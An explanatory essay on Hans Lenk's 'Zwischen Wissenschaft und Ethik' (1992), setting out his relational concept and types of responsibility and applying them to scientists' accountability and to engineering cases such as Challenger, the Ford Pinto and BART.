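# Hans Lenk's "Zwischen Wissenschaft und Ethik" (1992): responsibility in science and technology

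## The book, its author and his concept of responsibility

*Zwischen Wissenschaft und Ethik* ("Between Science and Ethics") is a collection of essays by the German philosopher Hans Lenk. The Frankfurt publisher Suhrkamp published it in 1992 as number 980 in its academic paperback series. The essays are about responsibility in science and technology, particularly who is accountable for the results of research and of large technical projects.

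Lenk (1935–2024) was professor of philosophy at Karlsruhe from 1969 to 2003 and president of the German Philosophical Society from 1991 to 1993. He rowed in the German eight that won Olympic gold in Rome in 1960. A radio portrait, Ö1's *Hans Lenk, Philosoph und Olympiasieger im Rudern* (2026), credits him with about 150 books and describes him as a "pragmatic realist" who held that people can describe the world only by interpreting it. He likewise regarded responsibility as an interpretation that people place on what someone does.

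He had been interested in the ethics of technology for at least a decade when the book appeared. Lenk (1981) complained that both philosophers and the technical and scientific faculties had neglected the subject. Perhaps, he wrote, the specialists found it too vague for exact solutions and the philosophers did not care to descend to the practical problems of industry. The classification of responsibilities he used in 1992 also dates from those years. He thought his diagrams of it had first appeared in 1982, and he printed them again in 1987 in *Technik und Ethik*, a volume he edited with the philosopher of technology Günter Ropohl.

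*Zwischen Wissenschaft und Ethik* can be confused with *Wissenschaft und Ethik* ("Science and Ethics"), an anthology that Lenk edited for another publisher, Reclam, in 1991. He contributed an introduction, an essay on a practical ethics of responsibility in the sciences and, with his Karlsruhe co-author Matthias Maring, a chapter on the moral problems of social scientists.

The account below relies on three of Lenk's later texts. *Technikbewertung* (Lenk and Maring, 1996), an article on technology assessment (the organised study and evaluation of a technology's consequences), refers readers to pages 26 and following of the 1992 book for a fuller treatment of the types of responsibility. It cites page 37 for the rule that averting harm comes before increasing someone's benefit. These two references connect the concept to the book. Lenk restated the concept in a lecture on engineers, printed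 in *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie* (Maring, 2009), and in a long essay on science in the yearbook *Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (Mieg, Lenk and Parthey, 2020). Details that appear only in these two restatements may be later than the book.

### A relation with six places

Lenk starts from the observation that people ascribe responsibility to one another. Lenk and Maring define being responsible as owing somebody an answer for one's own action and its results. An observer can record that a person has this duty, and a judging authority can impose it, perhaps for the first time, by calling the person to account. People therefore use the word "responsibility" both to describe and to judge, and Lenk takes the judging use to be the basic one.

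Every complete ascription has six places. An invented case shows how they work: a technician looks after the water in a public swimming pool.

| Place in the relation | The pool technician |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The technician on duty |
| For what? | The chlorine level of the water and its effects |
| Towards whom? | The bathers |
| Before which authority? | The manager of the pool |
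| By which standard? | The limit in the operating rules |
| Within which field of action? | The running of the pool during her shift |

"She is responsible" has little content until someone specifies the other five places. The third and fourth are distinct, though easily confused: the technician owes safe water to the bathers, while the manager judges whether she has provided it. Lenk treated some further features as secondary and not part of the relation itself: whether the ascription concerns the past or the future, whether the sanction behind it is formal, and whether the norm states what a person must, should or may do.

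A person can have a responsibility without accepting it, or be blamed for something that was not their responsibility. Lenk took this point from the philosophers Roman Ingarden and Elisabeth Ströker. For example, a technician may ignore her duty to measure the chlorine, or her manager may blame her for the night shift's mistake. Having a responsibility, accepting it and answering for it are therefore separate, but for Ströker they belong together ethically, since whoever has a responsibility ought to accept it and, in principle, answer for it.

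Lenk took a related distinction between facts and norms from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Whether someone acted intentionally is a question of fact, while whether others should hold that person responsible is a moral or legal question. The simple rule that people are responsible for their own intentional actions connects the two, but it has exceptions in both directions. Under strict liability, some people are liable for damage they never intended. Small children often act intentionally, but German civil law exempts them from liability for damage until they turn seven. Investigators could therefore establish everything that happened at the pool without settling who should be held responsible.

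Lenk argued that responsibility, though an interpretation, is not arbitrary. Ascriptions of responsibility have considerable social reality, he said, because they rest on norms that bind more than one individual and often carry sanctions. This explains why people care whether others hold them responsible. It does not show that the norms are good, and Lenk himself remarked that the Mafia has a very strict morality. His concept of responsibility as a relation does not provide a way to judge the norms, so his classification of types of responsibility has to provide one.

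### Four types of responsibility

Lenk and Maring distinguish four types, and mention religious responsibility as a possible fifth for those who believe.

**Responsibility for actions and their results** covers what a person brings about and what they fail to do. A technician may, for example, pour in too much chlorine or forget to measure it. Lenk added a combination of the two, the responsibility to actively prevent harm, which he found especially characteristic of inspecting engineers. He called this whole type a rather abstract scheme that still needs filling out, since it connects a person with an outcome but does not specify the standard for judging that connection.

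**Role and task responsibility** consists of the duties a person has through a job, an office or another social role, such as being a parent. A contract or job description may set out these duties, but they can also arise from habit, agreement or personal loyalty.

**Universal moral responsibility** falls equally on anyone in a comparable situation when the well-being of others is at stake. Lenk added "universal" to distinguish it from the moral codes of particular groups, such as the Mafia's. A bather who sees a child gasping at the edge of the pool has this responsibility whether or not he works there. It often arises from such direct encounters, but Lenk extended it to remote effects, such as those of coffee prices, which can threaten the livelihood of growers in developing countries. Lenk and Maring want moral judgments of an action to weigh both intentions and consequences, because they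 consider neither sufficient alone.

**Legal responsibility** depends on statutes and courts, and its meaning varies between fields of law. In his 2020 essay for Mieg and colleagues, Lenk conceded that he and his co-workers had still not found a really clear diagram of it.

The same essay has a longer list, which includes teachers' responsibility, "system responsibility" and a reflexive "meta-responsibility". This suggests that the list was a working inventory, which Lenk extended as cases required, rather than a system derived from a principle. The four types are also not quite on the same level, because responsibility for actions links a person to an outcome, while roles, morality and law supply the standards. Lenk and Maring offer the division only for orientation and expect real cases to fall under several types at once.

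### Looking back for blame and looking ahead to prevent harm

In the lecture that Maring printed, Lenk objected that the public, and above all the courts, still treat responsibility too much as the search for a scapegoat after the event. He had already made this complaint in 1984, when he asked in his university's magazine what use it would be if the head of a nuclear power station resigned after the worst conceivable accident. A physicist from Jülich replied in a furious letter that the engineer's responsibility for keeping such an accident under control was written into law and enforceable in court. Two years later, the Chernobyl accident happened and the head of the plant lost his post. Lenk, who tells the story in his essay for Mieg and colleagues, thought the search for a scapegoat resembled a ritual of powerlessness.

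Lenk was surely right that a resignation repairs nothing. But the physicist had a better point than Lenk granted him, because a legal duty to keep a reactor under control is a duty to prevent something. Legal responsibility concerns the future as well as the past, and so do the other types of responsibility. One can ask the pool technician why the chlorine rose last Tuesday and what she has to do to keep it from rising next Tuesday.

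The philosopher Hans Jonas had made the forward-looking question central in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979). He took parents' responsibility for their children as his model and argued that the powerful are responsible for those who depend on their power. According to Lenk, Jonas at first wanted this responsibility of care to replace the traditional responsibility for one's own faults, but gave up the idea in discussion with him. Lenk kept both kinds of responsibility, so people also remain answerable for what they have already done.

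Responsibility for preventing future harm usually involves more people than blame for past harm. The technician alone may be to blame for the bad water, but the manager who draws up the inspection schedule and the firm that maintains the measuring device can also help to prevent a repetition. To describe this, Lenk and Maring turn to the American philosopher John Ladd, who defines moral responsibility as a relation between persons in which one party does something, or ought to do or refrain from something, that affects the other's well-being in an important respect. This definition does not limit how many people can stand in the relation. Ladd calls moral responsibility "non-exclusive" because one person's having it does not release anyone else. It also comes in degrees. Blame and punishment, by contrast, need a particular bearer and tend to exclude others.

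Ladd gave this definition in an essay on Bhopal, the Indian city where poisonous gas escaped from a chemical plant in 1984. Lenk used the same disaster in his engineering lecture. He said that the workers on duty thought they could finish their tea before raising the alarm, but also that they had far too little training to judge the danger and that nobody had adequately studied how toxic the gas was. A search for the culprit could stop at the workers. If responsibility is non-exclusive, however, their failure does not reduce the responsibility of those who should have trained them.

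Each of these people has what Lenk called co-responsibility (*Mitverantwortung*), a share in a responsibility that several people bear together. He argued that nobody can be solely responsible for something they did not cause alone, but that participants can be co-responsible to a degree that depends on their involvement, knowledge, influence and position.

Lenk did not think that co-responsibility is divided among the people who bear it; only the duty to pay damages comes close to that. In his example, all members of a parliament bear responsibility for its decisions, and a larger parliament does not leave each of them with less. Co-responsibility can still have degrees if the degree depends on what a person knew and could do, and not on how many others were involved. Lenk does not provide a way to measure the degree, and he said that workable models for distributing co-responsibility had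 yet to be developed.

### Why the types come into conflict

According to Lenk and Maring, conflicts of responsibility typically are, or arise from, overlaps between different types of responsibility. Lenk obtained these types by filling in the six places differently, so the same person can bear two types of responsibility for the same action at once.

Suppose the chlorine reading is too high on the morning of a swimming competition, and the manager tells the technician to keep the pool open. As an employee, she is responsible to the manager for the smooth running of the day, and her contract sets the standard. She also knows that the water can injure people. Anyone who knew this and could close the pool would be morally responsible towards the swimmers, and the standard would be the protection of their health. She cannot meet both responsibilities. If a health regulation forbids opening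 the pool, she is also legally responsible for keeping it closed, but the conflict with her employer remains.

Types of responsibility can overlap without conflicting. On an ordinary morning, the technician does her job, obeys the law and protects the swimmers with the same act. Conflicts can arise within a single type, as when a parent's child falls ill during a shift and the parent cannot fulfil both roles at once. The classification is most useful against the common excuse of having only followed orders. A technician who says she did what the manager told her has answered for her role, but the swimmers can still hold her to account for her other responsibilities.

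Lenk drew up a list of priority rules for deciding which responsibility should prevail when responsibilities conflict. The disputes he dealt with concern three questions: what scientists are responsible for when others use their results, what employed engineers owe the public when their employer disagrees, and whether an organisation can itself be morally responsible.

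## Are scientists responsible for the uses of their research?

Lenk distinguished two kinds of responsibility and complained that scientists still confuse them. Internal responsibility means following the research community's own rules, which are to work carefully, record and publish results honestly, and treat rivals fairly. In his essay for Mieg and colleagues, he called these rules an ethos, not ethics in the strict sense, and thought they worked fairly well despite some notorious frauds. But a chemist can follow all of them while developing a poison gas. External responsibility is what scientists owe to the people their research may affect, whether as test subjects or through later uses of the results.

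Competition between researchers can even set the two against each other. Lenk cited Bernard Barber (1976), who studied American medical researchers and found that ambitious climbers and less successful scientists were the most inclined to disregard ethics in experiments on people. Lenk, a former Olympic rower, compared such research to a hidden foul or doping. But a foul in sport mostly harms another competitor, while one in research harms the test subject or a bystander.

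The dispute is about external responsibility. Hans Jonas and Lenk had both published their positions by 1979. The physicist Rudolf Mößbauer stated the opposing view most bluntly in 1994, so Lenk's replies to him came after the 1992 book.

### Mößbauer's denial

In *Zur Verantwortungsfrage in den Naturwissenschaften* ("On the Question of Responsibility in the Natural Sciences"), Lenk quotes the Nobel laureate Mößbauer, who told a student magazine at the University of Karlsruhe that in basic research "one has no responsibility at all", because physicists are only trying to understand how nature works. Mößbauer said applied physics was different, though he thought Germans wildly exaggerated that too. He added that nobody can simply forbid science, and that if Germany stopped doing it, it would go on somewhere else.

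The biochemist Ernst Chain had already given a better argument for the first claim in 1970. He held that descriptive study of the laws of nature is ethically neutral. A scientist who discovers a fundamental law cannot have suspected at the outset how others would use it, and blaming him afterwards amounts to demanding that he know his results before he starts. Chain concluded that society must answer for the use. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe argued similarly that people cannot be responsible for more than they have the power to influence, and that decisions about the use of science belong to public political life. On this view, basic researchers cannot foresee or control what others do with their work.

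### Jonas's duty of care

Jonas's argument in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, which Lenk (1981) sets out at length in *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht* ("The Challenge of Technological Power to Ethics"), starts from power. According to Jonas, traditional ethics dealt mainly with people who met face to face, and nobody was blamed for the unintended later effects of a well-meant, carefully executed act. That was reasonable while humans could do little lasting damage to nature. But modern technology can alter the whole biosphere, its effects add up, and some of them are irreversible.

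Jonas therefore extended the responsibility of care to the rest of nature and to people not yet born, who can give nothing in return. He proposed a new imperative, modeled on Kant's: act so that the effects of your action are compatible with genuine human life continuing on earth. In his view, people may risk their own lives but not the existence of humanity.

Chain treated ignorance of the consequences as an excuse, but Jonas saw it as a reason for restraint, because human power now exceeds human foresight. He made fear a first duty, meaning well-founded fear for something vulnerable rather than timidity. He expected this restraint to require a great deal of politically imposed discipline. His argument about what humanity may do is powerful, but it is less helpful to an individual physicist who wants to know her own obligations.

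Lenk found the imperative less new than Jonas believed. Kant had already required people to treat humanity as an end in itself, and Lenk saw no difficulty in extending this to collective action and future generations. This objection concerns Jonas's originality and does not refute the duty itself.

### Lenk's graded share

Lenk made a similar point in 1979, writing that new possibilities of action bring "extended and modified possibilities of responsibility". In his essay for Mieg and colleagues, he recalled doing so at the same time as Jonas and put the point more strongly, saying that extended possibilities of action generate extended responsibilities.

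Lenk differed from Jonas mainly in asking how much of this responsibility falls on each person. He described scientists as having "co-responsibility without sole responsibility". He thought it unrealistic to call them neutral, and equally unrealistic to hold them solely responsible for what politicians, generals and firms do with a result. In his view, each scientist's share depends on knowledge, influence and position. Otto Hahn, whose experiments revealed nuclear fission, was therefore not responsible for the atomic bomb, while Edward Teller, the leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb, was co-responsible for that weapon.

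The philosopher Jürgen Mittelstraß, in *Ethics in Science*, rejects the idea that scientists need an ethics of their own. He argues that they face moral claims as citizens, and he warns against the notion that a scientist is responsible for more than a citizen. He disagrees with Lenk less than this suggests, because Lenk's universal moral responsibility also depends on the situation, not on the profession, and a scientist who knows of a danger is in a situation that few other citizens share. Mittelstraß does grant scientists a special responsibility, because outsiders cannot supervise scientific thinking, but he leaves it to the profession's ethos. Lenk could not accept leaving it to the ethos, which he describes as covering the conduct of research but not its uses.

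### Basic and applied research

Mößbauer's position depends on a distinction between basic and applied research. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker drew such a distinction between the discoverer, who by definition cannot know the applications beforehand, and the inventor, who works towards one. Hahn, for example, discovered fission, which others used to invent the bomb.

Lenk thought the distinction plausible but too simple. He objected that basic research and technical development overlap in genetics, and Mittelstraß makes the same observation about genetic research in medicine. Lenk kept pure discovery and technical application as the two ends of a scale and placed most present-day research between them.

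This does not refute Mößbauer, because a blurred boundary still leaves clear cases on both sides, and Lenk's own acquittal of Hahn is one of them. A remark by Robert Oppenheimer raises a stronger objection. Oppenheimer led the scientific work of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He rejected responsibility for the bomb and its use on the grounds that the work had been basic research, though he also said that the physicists had had an experience of sin that would never leave them. If the people who built a bomb can call their work basic research, that label cannot determine what they are responsible for. Hahn has a different excuse, which is that he could not have known what he would find and did not build the weapon.

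### What scientists can foresee

Andrew Belsey, a philosopher who replied to Chain in 1978, agreed that nobody can demand exact predictions. But he argued that scientists in dangerous fields can estimate likely results, and that a scientist with good reason to expect a government to misuse a discovery should not hand it over. He regarded this as part of ordinary human responsibility. His reply also weakens Chain's argument about what researchers could know at the beginning, because they go on working, publishing and advising after the uses have become clear.

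Foresight also depends on the individual scientist, not only on the field. According to Lenk, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear bomb based on a chain reaction in about 1933 and secretly patented it in England. That was some five years before the experiments that led to Hahn's discovery.

Fritz Haber's science was put to one use that he intended and another that he could hardly have foreseen. In the First World War Haber, the chemist who had developed the synthesis of ammonia, proposed placing steel cylinders along the German trenches, each filled with 20 kilograms of chlorine. When the wind was favourable, soldiers would release the gas, which is heavier than air and would sink into the trenches opposite. The German army did this at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915, in the first systematic large-scale use of poison gas, and Haber accompanied the operation. The enemy troops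 fled in panic, but the German command had not trusted the gas enough to keep sufficient reserves ready, and a year later the two sides were still fighting over the same trenches. Haber later defended the quick death by gas as a "humanisation" of war.

Haber also continued his research after the war, including work on decontaminating flour. The substance used for this, Zyklon A, violated the victorious powers' prohibitions. The Nazis later used an altered form, Zyklon B, to murder people in concentration camps, including some of Haber's relatives. Lenk mentions this only in a footnote, but it is a good test of his criteria. Haber had the knowledge, the influence and the intention at Ypres, but no influence over the camps, where the Nazis committed these murders years after his death.

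The physicist Max Born recalled that Ernest Rutherford, one of the founders of nuclear physics, declined an invitation to Born's house because Haber was also coming and Rutherford did not want to shake hands with the inventor of gas warfare. Rutherford had worked on weapons himself, but he distinguished acceptable weapons from "means of extermination". He held Haber to account for external harm, without any suggestion that Haber had broken the internal rules of science. The episode does not show that Rutherford's distinction was correct. It also does not count against Mößbauer, since gas warfare is plainly an application of research.

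Some of Lenk's allies expected more foresight from scientists than he did. Karl Popper thought that only natural scientists could foresee dangers such as population growth or the rising consumption of oil, and Lenk objected that these are not purely scientific problems. Werner Buckel, a physicist at Lenk's university, said in a 1995 lecture, fifty years after the first atomic test, that it was dishonest for scientists to disown the consequences of research because they gladly take credit for the good ones. He said they should point out all conceivable consequences, whether or not this suited those who paid for the research. Lenk admired the lecture but remarked that nobody could meet that demand.

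Lenk's own record supports his argument. Jonas had warned that even clean energy from nuclear fusion would heat the environment, and had mentioned a greenhouse effect and melting polar ice. In 1981, Lenk called the danger heavily overdramatised for the time being, citing the vast expanses of Arctic ice he had seen from the air. He was answering a point about waste heat, not carbon dioxide, but he did not ask whether the ice might melt for another reason. His later priority rules refer to the climate crisis.

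This uncertainty supports Jonas's call for caution but leaves open how much caution is enough. The philosopher Robert Spaemann held that the state had to prevent nuclear power stations from operating, because the present generation may not judge what it leaves behind by its own preferences. Lenk replied that so strict a standard would also have forbidden motor traffic. He wanted to weigh benefits against risks, counting the foreseeable interests of later generations and protecting their ability to live decently. This is more workable than banning every irreversible risk, but it depends on estimates that are often wrong.

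### "Someone else would do it"

Mößbauer's remark that research would continue elsewhere is mainly an argument against bans, and as such it has some force. Buckel also opposed bans, with a few exceptions, because people need research to solve new problems. Neither argument settles whether the person who does the research is responsible for it.

Lenk quoted the remark without examining this difference, but a reply follows from his account of co-responsibility. Suppose ten physicists could each make a calculation needed for a weapon, and one of them does. If being replaceable excused whoever made it, nobody would be responsible for a calculation that someone had knowingly made. Sharing the work with a colleague would not cancel her responsibility, so the fact that a colleague could have done it cannot cancel it either. Replaceability can still matter to her decision, since her refusal may achieve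 little.

The Manhattan Project began with a stronger form of the argument. American scientists and politicians believed that they had to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by Szilard, recommending that President Roosevelt develop the weapon. The thought that someone else would build the bomb was a reason to act here, because it mattered greatly who had it first. Apart from the damage to German science, Mößbauer gave no comparable reason for doing the research in Germany rather than elsewhere.

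A reason like this can lapse, as it did when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Some of the scientists then tried to prevent the use of the bomb on cities. A report named after James Franck, who had once belonged to Haber's gas research group, called for a demonstration over an uninhabited area or the sea in front of invited Japanese officers. In June and July Szilard organised a petition. Teller wrote to him on 2 July that he had no hope of ever clearing his conscience, that a real sense of duty would have kept him from such work, and that neither protest nor political intervention could save their souls. President Truman nevertheless ordered the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

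Teller later maintained that scientists are responsible for knowledge but not for how people apply it. His letter is moving, but it proves only that he once accepted a responsibility he afterwards denied. Better evidence that he and his colleagues shared responsibility is that they knew what they were building. Their failed protests also support the other half of Lenk's formula, because the final decision was not theirs. Von Weizsäcker reproached the American physicists for giving up that decision too early, but Lenk doubted that they ever had much say in it. Lenk conceded that the case reveals little about ordinary research, since most scientists never face such a wartime predicament.

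Refusal is more likely to work when many experts refuse together, because replacements are harder to find. In 1957, eighteen German nuclear scientists, including Born and Hahn, publicly opposed nuclear weapons for the West German army and refused to work on them. In his chapter of the yearbook, Harald Mieg writes that their declaration had a lasting influence on public debate.

Lenk was sceptical of more permanent arrangements. He thought that ethics committees were useful for experiments on people, but that a general committee for all of science would be as overtaxed as the individual researcher. He liked the idea of a scientists' oath modelled on the Hippocratic oath, versions of which had circulated since 1946, but considered it too abstract and too hard to enforce. He put most of his hope in training young scientists to discuss concrete cases. This is a modest remedy, given his belief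 that scientific careers have built-in incentives to break ethical rules.

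## What engineers owe the public when their employer disagrees

A scientist who has doubts about a project can often choose another, but most engineers have less freedom. Lenk's co-editor Günter Ropohl wrote in his chapter of Maring's edited volume that more than three quarters of engineers are employees or civil servants, who must follow instructions and keep their employer's business confidential. Lenk said that firms, including one on the Rhine, had told engineers to dump waste in the river at night. An engineer's role duty is to follow such an instruction, but her universal moral responsibility is to protect the people downstream.

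Professional codes of ethics contain duties to both the public and the employer. Lenk and Ropohl reprinted one such code in 1993, and the schoolbook publisher Klett reproduces it in its teaching material. The code requires engineers to put the safety, health and welfare of the public above everything else, and also to act as conscientious agents of their employers. The public comes first in principle, but an engineer still needs to know how to weigh a particular danger against a particular instruction. Lenk and Maring wanted codes to include priority rules for such cases.

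### The priority rules

Lenk took his first four rules from the American philosopher Patricia Werhane's *Persons, Rights, and Corporations* (1985). An invented case shows how the rules apply in order. A reservoir is so full that its dam may burst, and the engineer on duty can release the water into either of two inhabited valleys.

1. **Basic moral rights come before benefits.** The residents' right to life outweighs the electricity that the operator could sell by holding the water back.
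2. **If equally important rights conflict and nobody can satisfy them all, look for a compromise that considers everyone equally.** The residents of both valleys have the same rights, so the engineer should try to divide the water between them.
3. **After weighing everyone's rights, choose the solution that does the least harm.** If she cannot divide the water, she should send it where it will do less damage.
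4. **Only then weigh benefit against harm.** If several acceptable ways of releasing the water remain, she may consider which of them saves more for the turbines.

Lenk also gave rules for setting priorities. Universal moral responsibility normally comes before role responsibility, and the public good comes before particular non-moral interests. He took from the German technical standard DIN 31000 the rule that, in cases of doubt, safety requirements have priority over economic considerations.

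The full list has twenty rules and dates from 2009, so much of it may be newer than the 1992 book. Other rules cover the environment and future generations. The last rule places "concrete humanity", meaning humane judgment of the particular situation, above abstract principles. It keeps people from applying the list mechanically, but it also makes the list less useful in an argument with a manager, who can claim to be judging the situation too.

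### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. A brittle rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rockets, had long considered the seals a weak point, especially below freezing, and the forecast for launch day was cold. In a telephone conference with NASA the evening before, project leader Allan McDonald and seal expert Roger Boisjoly opposed the launch. NASA's project manager, Larry Mulloy, pressed for it and pointed out that there was no temperature limit for launches.

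Thiokol's staff then conferred among themselves. Robert Lund, a senior engineer in the company's management, had sided with McDonald and Boisjoly. His superior Jerry Mason, also an engineer, told him to swap his engineering hat for his "management hat". Lund yielded and approved the launch. Mulloy reported the approval to his own superiors without mentioning the objections.

Lenk told this story in his engineering lecture without applying his rules to it, but they give a fairly clear answer. The astronauts' right to life comes first. Thiokol had no equal right to reconcile with it. Werhane's list of basic rights includes private property, but a postponement would have threatened the company's business without taking its property. Postponing would also have done the least harm. The advantages of launching on time should therefore have counted only after someone had answered the engineers'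 objections.

Volunteering for a dangerous job did not weaken the astronauts' claim, because accepting the ordinary dangers of spaceflight does not mean accepting a specific danger that others know about and do not disclose.

Mason was asking Lund to switch from the role of engineer to that of manager. A manager may have to consider a customer's wishes in a way that a seal expert does not. But universal moral responsibility depends on what a person knows and can do, and Lund knew the same things in both roles.

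The rules are least precise about doubt. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and Mulloy treated the absence of a temperature limit as permission to launch. Under the DIN rule, doubt counts in favour of safety. The rule is convincing in this case because the experts could point to a specific component, a dangerous temperature and a forecast. But every launch involves some doubt, and Lenk accepted that absolute safety is impossible. The rule does not specify how serious a doubt must be, so it cannot replace the engineers' technical judgment.

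### The Ford Pinto

Ford produced the Pinto, a small car, from 1971. Lenk wrote that Ford developed it in such a hurry that it built the machine tools before crash-testing the prototypes. In rear-end collisions, the fuel tank could tear open and the car could catch fire. According to Lenk's lecture, Ford refused to fit an 11-dollar plastic buffer or a 5-dollar rubber lining because it had calculated that compensating the victims would be cheaper.

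Lenk and Maring printed the calculation as a particularly crass example of how not to assess a product:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths by burning avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicles saved | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost:** cars and light trucks altered | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137 million** |

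The arithmetic is right, apart from rounding, but the calculation was not about the Pinto. *Pinto Madness*, the 1977 Mother Jones article that made the calculation famous, put the car's production at half a million a year, so 12.5 million vehicles would have been 25 years' worth of Pintos. The total also includes 1.5 million light trucks. According to the trade publication WardsAuto's summary of later work by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, the memo concerned American vehicles in general and fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who themselves put a monetary value on human life, and it did not discuss the cost of lawsuits.

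Lenk's figure of about 9,000 deaths in four years is also far too high. The federal road safety agency counted 27 deaths between 1970 and mid-1977 in Pintos that caught fire after rear-end collisions. Lenk's figure may be a count of deaths in burning vehicles of all makes. He also said that nearly twenty million of these dangerous cars had reached customers by 1977, but at half a million a year, Ford could have built only about three million.

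These corrections remove the evidence that Ford had put a price on its customers' deaths and found that they would cost less than a repair. They also undermine Lenk and Maring's claim that Ford had miscalculated even in business terms because there were far more accidents than it had assumed. The memo contained no estimate of Pinto accidents to compare with the actual number.

Ford was not blameless. Mother Jones also reported that the company had held off a federal safety standard for eight years, and that it needed only a few minor alterations to meet the standard in 1977. According to the textbook chapter *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*, the standard, which limited fuel leaks in accidents, was first proposed in 1968 and could have delayed the new car's release.

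Lenk's argument about the engineers holds even without the memo or thousands of deaths. Engineers who know that a tank tends to burst in ordinary collisions, and that a modest change would help, should press for the change even if the defect kills 27 people rather than thousands. The argument does depend on what Ford's engineers knew. Lenk quoted a senior engineer who was asked why nobody had kept raising the problem with the head of the company. The engineer replied that anyone who did would have lost his job at once. This suggests that some of them knew of the danger and kept quiet out of fear, though one remark cannot establish how many.

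Lenk's condemnation of the calculation should be narrower. He and Maring objected that it disregarded the victims' right to life, but they also distinguished a fundamental defect from a degree of safety. A company violates its customers' rights if it knowingly sells a defective car, but a regulator deciding how much protection to require against rare accidents cannot demand every possible measure. Lenk accepted this when he defended motor traffic despite its deaths. The memo was part of a regulatory dispute of this kind, so it is a poor example of the wrong Lenk had in mind.

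### The three engineers at BART

Managers of Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the railway around San Francisco, advertised its planned automatic train control as the best and safest in the world. Three BART engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, found serious defects while the system was still being planned. They warned their superiors, who called them troublemakers, and then approached the board. A board member who was also a mayor informed the local press. BART dismissed all three engineers without explanation or severance pay.

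The control system later failed, causing a train crash that injured several people, and independent studies confirmed the engineers' warnings. The engineers sued, and their professional association, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), supported them with a legal brief. But they had hidden from management that they had prompted the board member to act, which damaged their case. Short of money, they accepted a settlement that Lenk considered unfavourable. Six years later, the IEEE gave each of them a certificate and 750 dollars.

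Lenk thought these three engineers were the only ones in his examples who had consistently met their responsibility to the public. In his view, Ford's engineers had fulfilled their roles but, in a sense, failed morally, because they neither persisted with their criticism nor went outside the firm. He hesitated to blame them, since they and their families might have lost their livelihood if they had persisted. The Challenger engineers objected clearly and later testified to the commission that investigated the accident. Their company moved McDonald and Boisjoly to another department, which both saw as a punishment.

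Lenk was too generous in dismissing the BART engineers' concealment as a mere formality, since a professional who asks others to trust a warning should be truthful about how she raised it. But the concealment had no bearing on whether the trains were safe. The engineers certainly did their duty, and Lenk believed that they had also prevented fatal accidents. It is less certain how much they achieved, because by his own account BART rejected their warnings and a train crashed anyway.

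### Ropohl's objection

Ropohl doubted that appeals to individual engineers could achieve much. He began with the Berlin Congress Hall, whose roof partly collapsed in May 1980 (he gives the year as 1981), 23 years after it was built. One person died and four were injured, though hundreds could have died if the hall had been full. An engineer who played a leading part in building the hall had recognised by 1973 that it needed repairs. He warned the board of his construction company several times, in person and in writing. The board told him to keep quiet, relations at work deteriorated, and he took early retirement under a labour court settlement. He did not alert the public, partly out of loyalty to the firm and partly to avoid discrediting his field.

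Ropohl relied on the Roman legal principle that nobody has a duty beyond their abilities. He thought engineers could do a good deal within their own field, such as listing foreseeable side effects and asking other specialists to investigate a suspicion. But they often lack time, and they lack training in the social and ecological effects of their work. They also have no authority to decide for everyone else which risks are worth taking. Designers sometimes cannot know how their product will be used, as when a customer installs a diesel engine in a missile launcher instead of a bulldozer. When hundreds of specialists develop something together, nobody may be able to tell who should have noticed a particular danger.

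Employment law restricts engineers further. Ropohl described a case in which doctors at a pharmaceutical company refused to test a drug against radiation sickness because armies might use it in a nuclear war. The company dismissed them, but Germany's Federal Labour Court recognised their refusal as a decision of conscience. But an employee who refuses work on such grounds keeps the job only if the employer can find other work for them. Refusal may also achieve little if a less scrupulous colleague takes over. It would not have helped at the Congress Hall, where the company's fault was failing to act, so there was no work to refuse.

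Ropohl and Lenk disagree about how these obstacles affect the duty. Ropohl thinks they reduce individuals' capacity for responsibility, and therefore what anyone can demand of them. Lenk thinks the responsibility remains, though others should make it easier to bear. Ropohl's principle works well for the diesel engine, since nobody can prevent a use they could not have known about. It works less well for the threat of dismissal. That threat may excuse an engineer's silence, but she can still speak, as the three at BART did.

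The Congress Hall engineer had the expertise, the knowledge and years to act, so his case illustrates only some of the limits Ropohl describes. His employer's power and his own loyalty stopped him. He never took his warning outside the company, so it is unclear whether he could have prevented the collapse. Ropohl argues more convincingly that a society should not make its safety depend on people willing to ruin their careers.

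### Procedures and protection

Lenk argued that if people had to become martyrs to act morally, nobody could rely on morality. He concluded that codes of ethics needed procedures for handling conflicts, ombudsmen engineers could turn to, and protection for those who spoke out.

Lenk's model was the IEEE, which had set up an ethics board, collected anonymous case studies for students and published lists of "unethical" companies. He found the lists legally questionable but thought they had worked. In one case, an electrical engineer who warned of dangers in a new prosthesis could not persuade his employer to act, so he turned to the IEEE, whose ethics board intervened and secured a change. This is better evidence for Lenk's proposal than the BART prize, because the association acted while it could still affect the outcome. Ethics committees do not always focus on public danger. Lenk noted that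 many cases before the ethics committee of the National Society of Professional Engineers, another American association, concerned advertising and unfair competition.

The wording of the codes had also improved. Older ones had forbidden engineers to criticise their colleagues' work. Under a 1984 code of the American Association of Engineering Societies, engineers were to inform employers or clients formally of dangers to the public and, if necessary, to consider disclosing them more widely. Lenk read this as permitting and even requiring them to "blow the whistle" publicly, although the code only required them to consider doing so.

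Lenk recalled that at a conference in Bitburg in 1981 he had proposed ombudsmen and ethics committees for engineers, along with an ombudsman for future generations. His published paper from the conference suggests a federal commissioner for the interests of future generations and calls for professional ethics and training. It does not mention ombudsmen for engineers, so he may have proposed them only in discussion.

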